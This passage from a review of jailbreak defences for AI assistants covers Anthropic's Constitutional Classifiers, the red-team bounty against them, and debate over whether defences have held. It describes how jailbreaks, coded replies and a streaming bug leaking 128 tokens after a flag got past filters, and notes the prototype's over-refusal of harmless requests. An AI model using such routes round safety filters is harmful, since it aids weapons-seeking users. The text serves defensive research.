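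*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the filters that Anthropic built to keep its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted topics, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. Anthropic used a language model to write many prompts and replies on both kinds of topic. It then translated and reworded them, added known jailbreak techniques and had a model invent further attacks. The filters are language models fine-tuned on this data, so this defence also involves training on attacks.

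The input filter also learns to block attempts to set up a code. After every token, the output filter estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply immediately if the estimate passes a threshold. The filter checks this often because holding back the text until the reply was finished would make the assistant slower to use, and text the user has already seen can't be withdrawn.

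Sharma and colleagues aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. They reasoned that a non-expert would need reliable help with many steps and could not tell a right answer from a wrong one. One leaked answer matters much less by this standard than in HarmBench, which counts each request separately.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced jailbreakers, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, and nobody got more than six answers with the full level of detail.

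One report seemed to succeed because a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged a reply. The filter had correctly flagged the reply, but the system around it failed to cut the reply off immediately. No robustness score for a classifier would reveal this type of weakness.

These hours allow a rough estimate of the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak. Suppose such jailbreaks turn up at random, at a constant average rate per hour of work. If the rate were one per 1,000 hours, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 hours would be e^(−3), or about 5%. The test is reasonable evidence that this group needed more than 1,000 hours on average. Assuming a constant rate is crude, because a few experts may achieve more than hundreds of beginners, and people learn as they go.

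The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests to be a practical product. Sharma and colleagues then built a second version that focused on chemical weapons. In an automatic test on jailbreaks held out from training, it refused more than 95%, compared with 14% without the filters. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and raised the cost of running the assistant by 23.7%. The effort and cost figures come from different systems, because people spent their thousands of hours on the prototype and the second version had faced only the automatic test.

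Some attacks still got past the later filters. In a public challenge Anthropic ran in February 2025, four participants completed all eight stages, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that Anthropic has since developed. The new system adds probes, which are small classifiers that use the assistant's internal state, and a filter that evaluates the prompt and reply together. The filter should help with coded replies, whose meaning may be clear only from the prompt. British and US government testers and FAR.AI attacked versions of the system. Schwinn and colleagues feared that this kind of outside testing would become rare.

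### Has any defence held?

Many researchers expected every defence for assistants to fail because earlier image defences had been broken. Whether they were right depends on what counts as failure.

The expectation that defences would fail has been correct so far, if success means stopping every attack. TAP defeated R2D2 on most requests, CAT failed when an attacker could choose among several methods, and adaptive attacks broke the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Participants who failed to find a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's prototype still extracted some harmful information. MixAT has the best figures among the training methods, but they come from its own developers. The near-zero attack success rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned also came from the developers of the defences.

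People who secure buildings or computer networks usually judge a defence by how much time, skill and money an attack requires, rather than by so strict a definition. Defences have improved a good deal by that measure. Zephyr complied with most harmful requests when a user simply asked. Hundreds of people with a financial incentive spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's prototype without getting everything they wanted. The older record gave little reason to expect such resistance, since Carlini needs only about two days to check an image defence.

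This is partly because a filter can recognise forbidden content in a reply whatever prompt produced it, an advantage Schwinn and colleagues had pointed out.

The evidence for the more hopeful reading is also narrower, since it comes mainly from one company's tests on a small group of dangerous subjects with a fairly clear boundary. A filter for insults or misinformation would face far more disputed cases and would probably have to block more harmless text to be equally strict. Making jailbreaks harder to find on average also protects less than it seems to, because one person can find a universal jailbreak and thousands can copy it, as with the universal triggers of 2019. The developer then has to notice it and retrain the filter before many people use the jailbreak.

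The earlier pessimism was therefore justified for any single defence that a determined attacker had not yet tested. It was too imprecise as a forecast about whole systems, because it implied that they would break but not whether breaking them would take a few hours or several thousand.
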